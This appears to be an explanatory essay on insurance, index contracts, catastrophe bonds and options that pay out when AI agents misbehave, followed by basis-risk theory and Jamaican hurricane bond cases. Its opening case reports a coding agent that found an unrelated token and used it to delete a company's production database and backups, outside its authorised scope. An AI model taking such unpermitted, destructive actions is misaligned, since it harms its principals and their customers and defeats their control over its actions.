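# Insurance and options on the behaviour of AI agents

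## What a contract on an AI agent's behaviour is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as writing to a database or sending a payment, with little or no human review of each step. Agents sometimes take actions that nobody permitted, and several kinds of contract could pay out when that happens. Ordinary insurance repays a loss. Other contracts pay a fixed sum when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Others work like bonds or options, and the holder of an option can be paid without having lost anything. An incident at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 shows how these contracts differ.

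### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where engineers test changes away from the live system. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups stored on it.

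The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning drivers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

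Railway kept off-site copies in case of disaster, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently full. PocketOS and its customers still bore about 30 hours of disruption and a great deal of manual work. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's account mentions compensation or an insurance claim, though Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

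Crane had set the agent a staging task. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that he had no idea it could delete anything. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab agreed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. But the token carried account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway issues, and Railway's servers treated the command like any other authenticated request. The agent therefore had valid credentials but acted outside its authorised scope, which is the set of tasks, tools, data, amounts and counterparties that its principal (the person or company it acts for) has permitted. Such an action is a scope breach, whether or not it causes a loss.

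Insurers sort the resulting losses by who suffers them. A first-party loss falls on the policyholder, and for PocketOS that meant staff hours and interrupted business. A third-party loss falls on someone else, who may then claim against the policyholder. The rental businesses were third parties, and so were the drivers at the counter, who had no dealings with PocketOS. The labels depend on who holds the policy. If Railway or Cursor held it, PocketOS's loss would be a third-party loss. Liability insurance covers third-party losses for which the policyholder is legally liable, and typically pays for the policyholder's legal defence too (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). A customer who suffered a loss but had no legal claim would get nothing from it.

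### The vocabulary of insurance

The premium is the price the policyholder pays in advance. The deductible is the part of a loss the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Underwriting is deciding whom to cover, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter looking at PocketOS in March would have wanted to know where it kept its tokens and whether its backups shared a volume with its data. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, from other insurers so that they can survive a very large loss or many losses at once.

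Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, because someone else bears the cost. A company with full cover for lost data has less incentive to pay for a second set of backups, and a deductible restores some of that incentive. Adverse selection occurs when the insurer cannot tell riskier buyers from safer ones and the riskier buyers buy more cover. If the insurer charges everybody the same premium, the careful companies find it too expensive and drop out, leaving the insurer with the careless ones.

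### Four contracts on one deletion

PocketOS, its suppliers or a complete outsider could each have held a contract on what the agent did that Friday.

| Contract | Before any event | If the event happens | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity policy | PocketOS pays an insurer a premium | The insurer repays the loss above the deductible, up to the limit | Evidence of the cause and of the amount lost |
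| Index contract | PocketOS pays an insurer a premium | The insurer pays a pre-agreed sum | A measurement by a verifier that the contract names |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors put up money, and an AI developer pays them a yearly coupon | Investors forfeit some or all of the money, which funds payouts | A court award, a measured event or an industry-wide loss total |
| Option on behaviour | The buyer pays the seller a price | The seller pays the buyer a fixed sum | A public record or index that the terms name |

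**Indemnity.** An indemnity contract repays a proven loss. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of firms adopting AI with and without cover, uses a common form of it. The insurer pays a share *q* of the loss *L* above a deductible *D*, up to a limit *M*:

payout = min{ *M*, *q* × max(*L* − *D*, 0) }

Crane's post put no dollar figure on the whole loss, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the incident cost PocketOS $40,000, and would have cost $200,000 if the data had stayed lost. With a deductible of $10,000, a share of 90% and a limit of $500,000, the policy pays $27,000 on the smaller loss and $171,000 on the larger one. The main advantage of indemnity is that the payout rises with the loss. The drawback is that PocketOS would have to prove both what 30 hours of disruption cost and that the cause fell within the policy's wording. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI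 Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, doubts that the cause would fall within the wording of a typical cyber policy, because that wording assumes an intruder and there was none here.

An index contract, also called parametric cover, pays a fixed sum when an agreed measurement reaches a set level, so no one has to measure the loss. NAIC's *Parametric Disaster Insurance* (2023), a guide from the association of US insurance regulators, gives the example of a policy that pays $100,000 if an earthquake reaches magnitude 5.0. The contract also names the outside body that will confirm the measurement, and often a backup. Payment can then arrive in weeks, while an indemnity claim may take months or years.

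For PocketOS, the trigger (the event or measurement that causes a payout) might have been the deletion of a live storage volume with no human approval on record. If the agreed sum were $100,000, the payout would have exceeded PocketOS's loss by $60,000 once Railway found its off-site copies, and fallen $100,000 short of the loss if it had not. Basis risk is the chance of such a mismatch in either direction. An advantage of a payout that doesn't depend on the loss, as NAIC points out, is that the policyholder still gains from keeping the damage small, because the money is the same either way.

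A contract can also combine the two forms. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) describes hybrids that use a fast, observable trigger without relying on it entirely, and NAIC outlines one that pays a sum at once and settles the rest after the usual investigation. A hybrid would have suited PocketOS, which needed money on Saturday, before it knew what it had lost.

A catastrophe bond passes risk to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes one for AI developers. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money as collateral, and the developer pays them a coupon, which serves as a premium. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to fund payouts, and the investors lose that money.

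Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year. Investors want a margin of four to six times the expected loss on top of it, so the coupon is 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, or 10% to 14%. Five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 2% is a guess, and Reti and Weil call the true probability highly uncertain. At this scale the PocketOS deletion would be negligible, unless the same fault struck thousands of companies in the same week.

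Each kind of proof that could trigger a bond has a drawback. Reti and Weil expect a court award to be accurate but slow. A measured event would be quick, but someone must decide in advance which measurements reliably indicate a catastrophe. An industry-wide loss total avoids arguments over which developer was at fault, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, are less enthusiastic about these bonds. They note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and that someone must still do the expensive work of assessing the risk before investors will buy.

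An **option** on behaviour pays on a recorded event or an index of AI behaviour, whether or not its holder has suffered a loss. For example, a trader with no connection to PocketOS might pay $2 for a contract that returns $100 if a named database records another deletion of live data by a coding agent before the end of June. The law firm Steptoe points out that traders on prediction markets, where people trade similar contracts on elections and sport, bet against one another rather than against a house. One trader's gain is therefore another's loss, and both have reason to argue about the wording. Steptoe's example is a market on whether Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background without a microphone, and millions of dollars depended on whether that counted as performing.

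An option on the PocketOS case could settle on existing public records. AI Incident Database's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) is a press report filed under Incident 1469, and the incident's title qualifies the deletion with "reportedly". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that describes all the backups as deleted and the data loss as significant, but Railway still had its off-site copies. An option on "deletion" would probably have settled without much trouble, but one on "permanent loss of data" might have paid the wrong side if it had relied on that summary.

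### What people can buy today

Insurance for AI agents is on sale. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported on the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) describes the company as a firm that both certifies and insures agents. But most cover for agents probably comes from policies that nobody designed for them. Rosanes cites an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in such conventional policies.

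Traded contracts on misbehaviour are mostly still proposals. No developer appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond. The prediction market Kalshi has written terms for contracts on AI, but they concern how good a model is. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* pays $1 if a chosen company has the top-ranked model for coding on the LiveBench leaderboard on a set date, and its *AISPIKE* uses scores from another leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Buyers of either can collect without having suffered a loss, so the legal and trading arrangements for an option on behaviour already exist, but there is no index of misconduct to base one on. A few contracts on misbehaviour may exist as private deals between two parties, known as over-the-counter contracts, which are not publicly listed.

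Polymarket, another prediction market, has listed the nearest thing to a traded option on what an agent does. The contract paid out if an AI agent associated with Moltbook, a platform for such agents, sued a human in a US court by 28 February 2026. The data site Struct lists 1,372 traders and $663,000 in volume, with late trades pricing "Yes" at about 99.9 cents on the dollar. Court records were the main proof, and filing the suit was enough, even if a judge later dismissed it. The terms also accepted a suit that a human filed on an agent's behalf, so a trader holding "Yes" could have triggered the payout for little more than the cost of filing.

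### Match, proof and conduct

For each of these contracts, we can ask whether the payout matches the loss, whether both sides can verify the trigger, and whether the contract changes anyone's conduct.

PocketOS shows how hard it can be to match a payout to a loss, because its loss changed so much within days. On Saturday the loss was three months of records, but a few days later it was mostly time. A payout fixed on Saturday would have looked too small that day and generous by the middle of the following week.

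The breach is hard to verify, even though the event had many witnesses. The best-known evidence is the text the agent produced when Crane asked it to explain itself, which he called a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened, and recommends session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but its warning is correct, because a language model will write a fluent account of its reasons whether or not the account is true. Railway's records don't establish a breach either, since they show a valid token and a valid command. The breach appears only when someone compares the command with what Crane had permitted, and the wording of his rules makes even that comparison uncertain. The rule the agent said it had broken forbade destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's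 code history. Deleting a storage volume through Railway's servers is not a git command. An insurer that had defined a breach by the literal wording of that rule alone could have refused to pay.

Within days of a public embarrassment, Railway changed its system so that deletions sent by software now wait 48 hours before becoming final, as deletions made through its dashboard already did. An insurer might have required the same delay beforehand, or charged more without it, but whether insurers actually do this is an empirical question.

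Options raise the opposite worry, that a contract will make harm more likely. When Kalshi proposed contracts on airport-wide flight cancellations in July 2026, critics warned that airport workers might collude to cancel flights or that criminals might phone in fake threats (Fortune, 2026). Kalshi's rules barred insiders, including airport and union officials, from trading, but it still held the contracts back. *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with new JFK airport wager* (Roberts, 2026) describes its cautious return later that month. An agent may be easier to sabotage than an airport. A misleading instruction and a token left in the wrong file may be enough to make it delete a database, and the people who run the agent are best placed to arrange this.

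## The theory of basis risk

A fixed payout to PocketOS could have been far too large or far too small, depending on whether Railway found its off-site copies. Economists have studied this mismatch closely in crop and hurricane insurance. Most of their results apply to AI agents, because the mathematics depends only on how often the loss and the trigger occur together.

### Loss minus payout

The mismatch in any year is the holder's loss minus the payout, ignoring the premium. Downside basis risk is the risk that the mismatch is positive, so the payout doesn't cover the loss, and upside basis risk is the risk that it is negative, so the holder receives more than they lost.

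Measured basis risk depends on which losses count. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016) describes a Ghanaian maize farmer who has drought insurance but loses her crop to locusts and floods. The policy worked as intended if only drought losses count, but it failed if all harvest losses do. Similarly, a contract covering deleted storage volumes would look good or bad depending on whether the company's loss from an agent that overpays a supplier is counted.

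The rest of this section uses an invented example. A company faces a 4% chance each year that an agent acts outside its authorised scope and costs the company $1 million. It buys an index contract that pays $1 million whenever a trigger fires. The trigger fires in 6% of years, 3% with a loss and 3% without, so it catches three quarters of the losses. A fair premium, meaning one equal to the average payout, is $60,000 a year, although the company's average annual loss is $40,000.

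| What happens | Chance | Loss minus payout | Company's result after the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, trigger silent | 93% | 0 | −$60,000 |
| Loss, trigger fires | 3% | 0 | −$60,000 |
| Loss, trigger silent | 1% | $1,000,000 | −$1,060,000 |
| No loss, trigger fires | 3% | −$1,000,000 | +$940,000 |

Half of the premium pays for false alarms. The company gets that money back on average, but in years when it has no loss to cover. In 1% of years it pays the premium, suffers the loss, and receives nothing.

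### Measuring the mismatch

People compute the probability of a loss without a payout in at least three ways. In the example, it is 1% of all years, about 1.1% of the years in which the trigger is not met, and 25% of the years with a loss. Gatzert, Schmeiser and Toplek (2010), in *An Analysis of Pricing and Basis Risk for Industry Loss Warranties*, use both conditional versions and also measure the average payment that the buyer misses, which here is $10,000 a year. A seller will prefer to quote the 1%. The 25% is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the contract will pay after a loss, and Morsink and colleagues recommend tracking this measure for catastrophic losses.

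Correlation is the more familiar measure. For the example it is

(0.03 − 0.04 × 0.06) / √(0.04 × 0.96 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.59

The best possible hedge removes a share of the loss's variance equal to the square of the correlation, about 35%. This hedge pays about $489,000 when the trigger fires, less than half of the $1 million loss, and reduces the standard deviation of the company's result from $196,000 to $158,000. If the company instead buys cover for the full $1 million, the standard deviation rises slightly, to $199,000, because the false payouts add more variation than the correct ones remove.

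Correlation has two weaknesses as a guide for buyers. It ignores the size of the payout, so a contract that paid $1 on this trigger would have the same correlation of 0.59 as one that paid $1 million. It also treats missed losses and false alarms alike. The correlation would be 0.59 for a trigger that never fired falsely but caught only 36% of losses, and also for one that caught every loss but fired falsely in 6.6% of years. A company that could not survive an uncovered loss would much prefer the second trigger.

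An index can also be highly correlated with an insurer's losses and still fail to trigger a payout when those losses are severe. Gatzert and colleagues simulated an industry loss warranty, a reinsurance contract that pays an insurer only if losses across the whole industry pass a set level. With a correlation of 0.8 between the insurer's losses and the industry's, industry losses did not reach the trigger in 57% of the cases where the insurer had a severe loss. The trigger was $5 billion, more than three times the average industry loss. Correlation describes the whole range of outcomes, and most of them fall far below that level.

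A finer index usually reduces basis risk. *The basis risk of catastrophic-loss index securities* (Cummins, Lalonde and Phillips, 2004) simulated Florida hurricanes and found that larger insurers could hedge almost as well with four regional indices as with contracts on their own losses. A single statewide index worked only for the largest insurers, whose business presumably resembled the state as a whole. A small company with one unusual agent is like the small insurers, most of which faced significant basis risk even with the regional indices.

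Morsink and colleagues propose another measure, the catastrophic performance ratio, which divides the average payout in years of catastrophic loss by the premium. In the example, the ratio is $750,000 / $60,000, or 12.5. For an Indian rainfall scheme they estimated a ratio of 1.01, so a farmer who had lost more than 70% of her crop got back, on average, roughly the premium she had paid.

### Clarke's theory of demand

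Researchers found that few poor farmers bought rainfall insurance, and that the most cautious bought the least. The usual explanations were distrust, lack of cash or poor understanding. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, showed that a well-informed, rational buyer might behave the same way.

His model has the four outcomes in the table above. A loss *L* occurs with probability *p* (4% in the example), the trigger fires with probability *q* (6%), and *r* is the probability of a loss with no payout (1%). The buyer chooses what share α of the loss to cover and pays a premium of *m* × *q* × α*L*, where *m* is the premium as a multiple of the fair price. The buyer is risk-averse, meaning an extra dollar is worth more to it when it is poor than when it is rich.

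Buying more cover narrows the gap between an ordinary year and a year in which a loss triggers a payout, as any insurance would. But it also leaves the buyer with less money after an uncovered loss, which was already the worst outcome, and more money after a false payout, which becomes the best outcome. Indemnity insurance that pays reliably has neither of these effects.

Now suppose that the buyer is infinitely risk-averse and cares only about the worst possible result. That result is −$1,000,000 with no contract and −$1,060,000 with full index cover, and even a little index cover makes it slightly worse than having no contract. This buyer therefore buys no index cover at any positive price. It would take full indemnity cover, because the worst result would then be the loss of the premium alone.

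A company's reserves can produce the same preference without any unusual psychology. With $1,030,000 in reserve, the company survives the loss without a contract, but full index cover creates a 1% chance that it fails. With $500,000 in reserve, full index cover cuts the chance of failure from 4% to 1%. Clarke similarly argues that a government that wants fewer people below the poverty line may favour index cover even when the buyers would rather have the subsidy in cash.

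Between indifference to risk and infinite aversion, demand first rises and then falls. If the premium is above the fair price, someone indifferent to risk buys none because the contract loses money on average, and someone infinitely averse buys none because it worsens the worst case. Only people in the middle buy. Clarke derives an exact formula for buyers whose aversion to risk, γ, does not change with their wealth:

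α = max{ 0, (1/γ*L*) × ln( [*A* + (1 − *A*)e^(−γ*L*)] / [*B* × (*C*e^(−γ*L*) + 1 − *C*)] ) }

*A* is the chance of a loss if the trigger fires, which is 50% in the example. *C* is the chance of no loss if it does not fire, about 98.9%. *B* equals *m*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *qm*) and reflects the effect of the price, so it is 1 when the premium is fair. To make γ*L* easier to interpret, the table also gives the most that each buyer would pay for complete indemnity cover against the 4% risk.

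| γ*L* | Most the buyer would pay for full indemnity cover | Index cover bought at the fair price | Index cover bought at 1.5 times the fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $51,000 | 55% | 0% |
| 1 | $66,000 | 60% | 16% |
| 2 | $114,000 | 68% | 47% |
| 4 | $286,000 | 72% | 61% |
| 10 | $678,000 | 38% | 34% |
| 20 | $839,000 | 19% | 17% |

Demand for this contract falls only among extremely risk-averse buyers, such as one who would pay $678,000 to remove a 4% chance of losing $1 million. A typical corporate treasurer is not that cautious. Clarke's result that the most risk-averse buyers buy no cover is therefore correct, but it probably matters little for a rare loss with a reasonably good trigger. Most buyers in the table should take between half and three quarters of full cover if the price is fair, and less if the price is higher.

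A more practical result of Clarke's is that no risk-averse buyer should take any cover if the average payout in loss years is no more than the premium. In the example, the average payout in loss years is 75% of the sum insured and the fair premium is 6% of it, so the seller would have to charge 12.5 times the fair price before every risk-averse buyer refused. This multiple equals the performance ratio. Clarke (2016), the published version of the paper, also presents a simple ratio for monitoring basis risk.

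The limit is much lower when payouts are common. Clarke applied his method to maize contracts that paid 29.7% of the maximum in an average year and 52.0% in the worst years. The ratio of the two puts the limit at about 1.75 times the fair price, and the unsubsidised Indian contracts he cites cost between 1.75 and 5.26 times the fair price. If the maize figures apply to those contracts, the farmers who didn't buy them were right. An index contract on frequent, small agent errors would also have a low limit, while one on rare disasters could cost far more than the fair price and still be worth buying.

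Clarke points out that *r* can also come from the insurer going bankrupt or an exclusion defeating the claim, and that the mathematics is the same. An indemnity policy with a one-in-four chance of not paying a valid claim would leave the company with the same 1% chance of an uncovered loss. It is doubtful whether many existing policies would cover what an AI agent does, so the fair comparison is between an index contract and the indemnity policy that the company can actually get.

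Lichtenberg and Iglesias object that buyers in Clarke's model can choose only how much cover to buy. Many crop insurance programmes also let farmers choose the index level at which payment starts. Lichtenberg and Iglesias find that when buyers can choose both, the best contract for them may not be the one with the lowest basis risk.

### Choosing the size of the payout

The designer of an index contract also has to decide how much it should pay when the trigger fires. A common approach is to choose the payout that minimises the average squared mismatch. The answer is the conditional expectation, which is the average loss among the cases where the trigger fires. In the example half of those cases involve a $1 million loss and half involve none, so the payout is $500,000. (The $489,000 hedge above is this figure minus the $10,638 average loss in years when the trigger stays silent.)

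This rule counts a dollar too little and a dollar too much as equally bad. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025) relaxes that assumption. Suppose that each dollar of shortfall matters *k* times as much as a dollar of overpayment, and square the weighted amounts before averaging them. The best payout is then an expectile of the loss, a kind of average that leans towards the high or the low outcomes. The expectile at level τ is the number *y* that satisfies

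τ × average shortfall below the loss = (1 − τ) × average excess above it

with τ = *k*²/(1 + *k*²). When *k* is 1, τ is one half and the expectile is the ordinary mean. In the example the arithmetic is unusually simple, because the loss given the trigger is either zero or $1 million with equal chances, and the expectile is τ × $1 million. If shortfalls count double, the contract should pay $800,000. If they count triple, it should pay $900,000.

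For an index with many possible readings, such as the number of records an agent has deleted, the same rule sets the payout for each reading at the expectile of the losses that go with it. This requires far more data than a yes-or-no trigger, because the designer has to know how losses are distributed at every reading.

Someone still has to choose *k*, and few companies could state their own value. *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) derives it from the buyer's risk aversion and the price of the contract. The paper compares all expectile payouts, each at the premium it would require, and finds the one that gives the buyer the highest expected utility. For a fixed payout there is at most one best weighting, and two conditions determine whether it exists.

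If the contract is poor value, the buyer wants the smallest payout on offer or no contract. One of Maier and Scherer's hypothetical buyers takes the smallest contract when the insurer adds 10% to the fair premium, but an otherwise identical buyer takes none when the insurer adds 20%. A buyer who always wants a larger payout would usually do better with full indemnity cover, unless the insurer charges much more for it.

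At 1.5 times the fair price, Clarke's formula gives the buyer with γ*L* = 4 61% cover, which is what the expectile rule would choose if shortfalls counted 1.25 times as much as overpayments. The far more cautious buyer with γ*L* = 20 wants 17%, which corresponds to a weight of only 0.45. The weight is below one because this buyer is saving its premium for the year when the trigger misses, not because it minds overpayment more than shortfall. Maier and Scherer suggest that an insurer might consider only weights of one or more, as the realistic ones, but this would give the most cautious buyers more cover than they want.

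No payout rule can help the buyer in years when a loss occurs but the trigger isn't met. The $500,000 and $900,000 contracts both pay nothing then, and a contract with a larger payout leaves the buyer worse off in those years because its premium is higher.

### Second triggers and gap insurance

A contract can require two things before it pays: the index trigger must fire, and the holder must prove a loss. Gatzert and colleagues write the payoff of such a double-trigger contract as

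payout = min{ max(*S* − *A*, 0), *M* } if the index passes its threshold, and otherwise zero

where *S* is the holder's own loss, *A* is the amount the holder bears first, and *M* is the most the contract pays. (*A* here is a sum of money, not the probability in Clarke's formula.)

In the worked example, requiring proof of loss removes every false payout. The contract pays in 3% of years instead of 6%, and the fair premium falls from $60,000 to $30,000. The contract removes about 74% of the variance, compared with 35% for the best hedge on the original trigger. But in 1% of years the company still loses $1 million and receives nothing, so its worst result improves only from −$1,060,000 to −$1,030,000. An infinitely risk-averse buyer would still refuse the contract, because the worst result without it is −$1,000,000. The company also has to document its loss, which brings back some of the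 delay and expense that index contracts are meant to avoid.

Gatzert and colleagues found that a lower industry threshold reduced basis risk but raised the price, because the contract paid more often. Raising the other trigger, *A*, reduced both basis risk and the price. This reduction in basis risk comes from how it is defined, since losses below *A* no longer count as losses that the contract should have covered.

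Gap insurance is an indemnity policy that covers missed losses by paying the difference between the holder's actual loss and the index payout. For the $1 million index contract, the gap policy pays $1 million in the 1% of years when a loss occurs but the trigger is not met, so its fair premium is $10,000. The company pays $70,000 for both contracts, and the most it can lose is $70,000. If it instead adds gap insurance to the double-trigger contract, the fair premiums are $30,000 and $10,000. The total of $40,000 is the same as for ordinary indemnity cover, and so are the payouts.

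A company would split the cover because the two parts have different running costs. Suppose the index contract sells at its fair price, while an indemnity policy costs 50% more than its average payout because the insurer has to investigate claims and allow for careless policyholders. Full indemnity cover then costs the company $20,000 a year more than it gets back on average. The index contract with gap insurance costs only $5,000 a year more than it gets back, because the insurer investigates only the 1% of years with a missed loss.

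Doherty and Richter (2002), in *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance*, proved a general version of this for buyers who care only about the mean and variance of their results. If the index contract has no transaction costs and its payouts correlate positively with losses, such a buyer always buys some of it and some gap insurance. Gatzert and Kellner (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Gap Insurance With Respect to Basis Risk*, extended the analysis to an insurer that maximises shareholder value while meeting solvency rules. They found that gap insurance could raise that value and reduce the risk of a shortfall at the same time.

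Even a little gap cover can change a very cautious buyer's decision. Clarke notes that refunding the premium after a missed loss would be enough. In the example, this would add about $600 to the fair premium. The company's worst result would then be −$1,000,000, the same as without a contract, but it would occur in 1% of years instead of 4%. An infinitely risk-averse buyer would go from no cover to full cover. Clarke doubts that a formal insurer could provide gap cover cheaply to small farmers, because somebody has to visit the farm. Checking a missed loss might cost less for a company whose agents keep good logs, although the company would still have to prove how much money it lost.

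### Option payoffs

An option on behaviour usually has one of two payoffs. A binary option pays a fixed sum if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. The worked example is a binary option if the contract doesn't require the holder to have anything at stake.

A call option on an index pays the amount by which the index exceeds a set level, called the strike. If the seller caps the payment, the payoff is

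min{ max(*I* − *A*, 0), *M* } = max(*I* − *A*, 0) − max(*I* − *A* − *M*, 0)

where *I* is the index, *A* the strike and *M* the cap. The right-hand side shows how a trader would build it: buy a call with a strike of *A* and sell another with a strike of *A* + *M*. Suppose that an index records the total losses caused by AI agents in one industry, and a company holds a contract on 1% of the layer between $200 million and $300 million. If the index reaches $250 million, the company receives $500,000. At $300 million it receives $1 million, and at $400 million it still receives $1 million.

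The same formula describes an ordinary layer of insurance if the policyholder's own loss replaces the index. Insurers call the strike a deductible and the cap a limit.

Near the threshold, the capped call gives the parties less reason to dispute the recorded loss than the binary option does. If a binary contract pays $1 million when the index reaches $200 million, a single dollar of recorded loss can decide whether the $1 million is paid, so both sides have a strong reason to fight over it. With the capped call, the same dollar changes the payout by one cent.

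### Pricing when nobody can trade the underlying behaviour

The standard theory of option pricing does not require an estimate of how likely an event is. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow, and an option pays $30 if the share rises. A trader can borrow $90 without interest, add $10 and buy the share. After repaying the loan, the trader has $30 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. This is exactly what the option pays, so the option must also cost $10. If it cost more, traders could sell it, make this trade and keep the difference, even if they disagreed about the chance of a rise.

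The seller of the contract in the worked example can't buy anything that rises in value when the agent breaches its scope, and holding cash reproduces none of the risk. Economists call such a market incomplete. Leaving interest aside, the absence of free profits implies only that the $1 million contract must cost between zero and $1 million, which is too wide a range to help a seller quote a price. Gatzert and colleagues include a pricing method based on replication in their comparison, but note that it requires instruments that can reproduce the contract's payoff.

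Insurers instead start from the expected payout and add a loading for risk. The simplest rule adds a percentage of the expected payout. With the 30% that Gatzert and colleagues use, the worked contract costs $78,000. Another rule adds a fraction of the payout's standard deviation, and with their 10% the contract costs about $83,700. Under this rule, the loading is proportionally larger for rare events. If the trigger fired in 1% of years instead of 6%, the loading would rise from about 40% of the expected payout to about 100%. A third rule bases the loading on the variance.

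Two further methods base the loading on factors outside the single contract. The first uses the return the seller could have earned elsewhere on the capital it must keep available for the payout. The second, the capital asset pricing model, includes a loading only for risk that moves with the whole financial market, on the grounds that investors can diversify the rest away. That loading might be close to zero for isolated agent errors, but it would be larger if the same failure hit many companies and their share prices together.

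These rules give widely different prices. In Gatzert and colleagues' simulations, the standard deviation rule gave the highest, with loadings between 55% and 120% of the expected payout, while the replication-based method added only 4% to 5%. Actual quotes for rare events were higher still. Market participants reported a loading of 70% for a contract that paid when industry losses passed $20 billion, but up to five times the expected loss for one that paid at $100 billion. The second figure is in line with the margin of four to six times the expected loss that Reti and Weil assume for AI catastrophe bonds.

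The buyer's and seller's attitudes to risk narrow the range. In the worked example, the company with γ*L* = 4 would pay at most about $184,000 for the full $1 million of index cover. It would pay $286,000 for indemnity cover, even though indemnity pays out less on average, and the $102,000 difference is the cost of the basis risk. A large insurer with one fortieth of the company's risk aversion would accept anything above about $63,000. Competition and bargaining determine the price between $63,000 and $184,000. At a loading of five times the expected payout, the contract would cost $360,000, and the company would cut its cover to about 17%.

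Insurers can also use prices from a related market as a guide. *Convergence of Capital and Insurance Markets* prices industry loss contracts by reference to traded catastrophe bonds. Lee and Yu (2002), in *Pricing default-risky CAT bonds with moral hazard and basis risk*, found that basis risk and moral hazard both lowered the value of such bonds substantially, so an insurer needs to adjust a bond's price before applying it to a contract with a different trigger. There is no established bond market for AI agents. If a prediction market listed the exact trigger in an insurance contract and attracted enough money, replication would then work, because the insurer could buy the listed contracts to cover its promise.

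Until then, the price depends on an estimate of how often the trigger fires. If the true rate in the worked example were 8% instead of 6%, a seller who charged $78,000 would lose money on average despite the 30% loading.

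## How index contracts have paid out in weather, pandemic and cyber risk

Governments, herders and companies have bought index contracts for years, so there is a record of how well the payouts matched the losses.

### Jamaica's bond in two hurricanes

In April 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond to back $150 million of hurricane cover for Jamaica. Under the published terms (World Bank 2024), investors earned a risk margin of 7% a year, about $10.5 million, on top of ordinary interest. The contract divides the island and nearby waters into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for a storm's central pressure, which is usually lower in stronger storms. If a storm's pressure is below a box's threshold when it crosses that box, the bond pays between 30% and 100% of the $150 million.

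Hurricane Beryl passed south of the island that July and crossed six of the boxes. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the storm's pressure was not low enough in any of them, so the bond paid nothing. Meenan calculated in *Hurricane Beryl* that a track 15 km further north, or a pressure reading 10 millibars lower, would have released at least $45 million.

Some critics blamed the trigger. Meenan disagrees, and his best argument is that the bond was meant for rarer storms. Under the designers' model, it had a 2.34% chance of paying in any year, or about once in 42 years, while Beryl was only about the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to Jamaica's economy. The government also had other money available, including a $207 million credit line that it appears not to have used. Meenan is probably right that the bond worked as designed. But he estimates that Beryl cost the government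 between $85 million and $200 million, and the bond covered none of it. Whether that is basis risk depends on which losses are included, as it did for the Ghanaian maize farmer.

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica directly in October 2025. Nine days after landfall, the risk modelling firm AIR Worldwide confirmed that Jamaica was due the full $150 million, based on the US National Hurricane Center's data on the storm's path and pressure (World Bank, 2025).

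| | Beryl, 2024 | Melissa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated damage | About $200 million (1.1% of GDP) | $8.8 billion (41% of GDP) |
| Catastrophe bond | Nothing | $150 million |
| Regional insurer, CCRIF | $26.6 million | $91.9 million |
| Both payouts as a share of damage | 13% | 3% |

The Beryl damage figure includes lost revenue, while the Melissa figure, from the World Bank (2025) and the Inter-American Development Bank, covers only physical damage. *Total loss and damage from Melissa estimated at US $12.2 billion* (Our Today, 2026) reports that Jamaica's planning institute later put Melissa's total cost at $12.2 billion, which lowers the share covered from 3% to 2%. So the two contracts together covered a larger share of the damage from Beryl, the case that drew the criticism, than from Melissa, the case the World Bank presents as a success. The trigger worked for Melissa, but the sum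 insured was a small fraction of the loss.

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF) paid after both storms because its trigger is different. Its cyclone policy uses a model to estimate losses from wind and storm surge, so a storm does not have to cross a particular box at a particular pressure (Insurance Journal, 2025). The World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025) reports that $21.1 million of the Melissa payout came from a separate policy on heavy rainfall.

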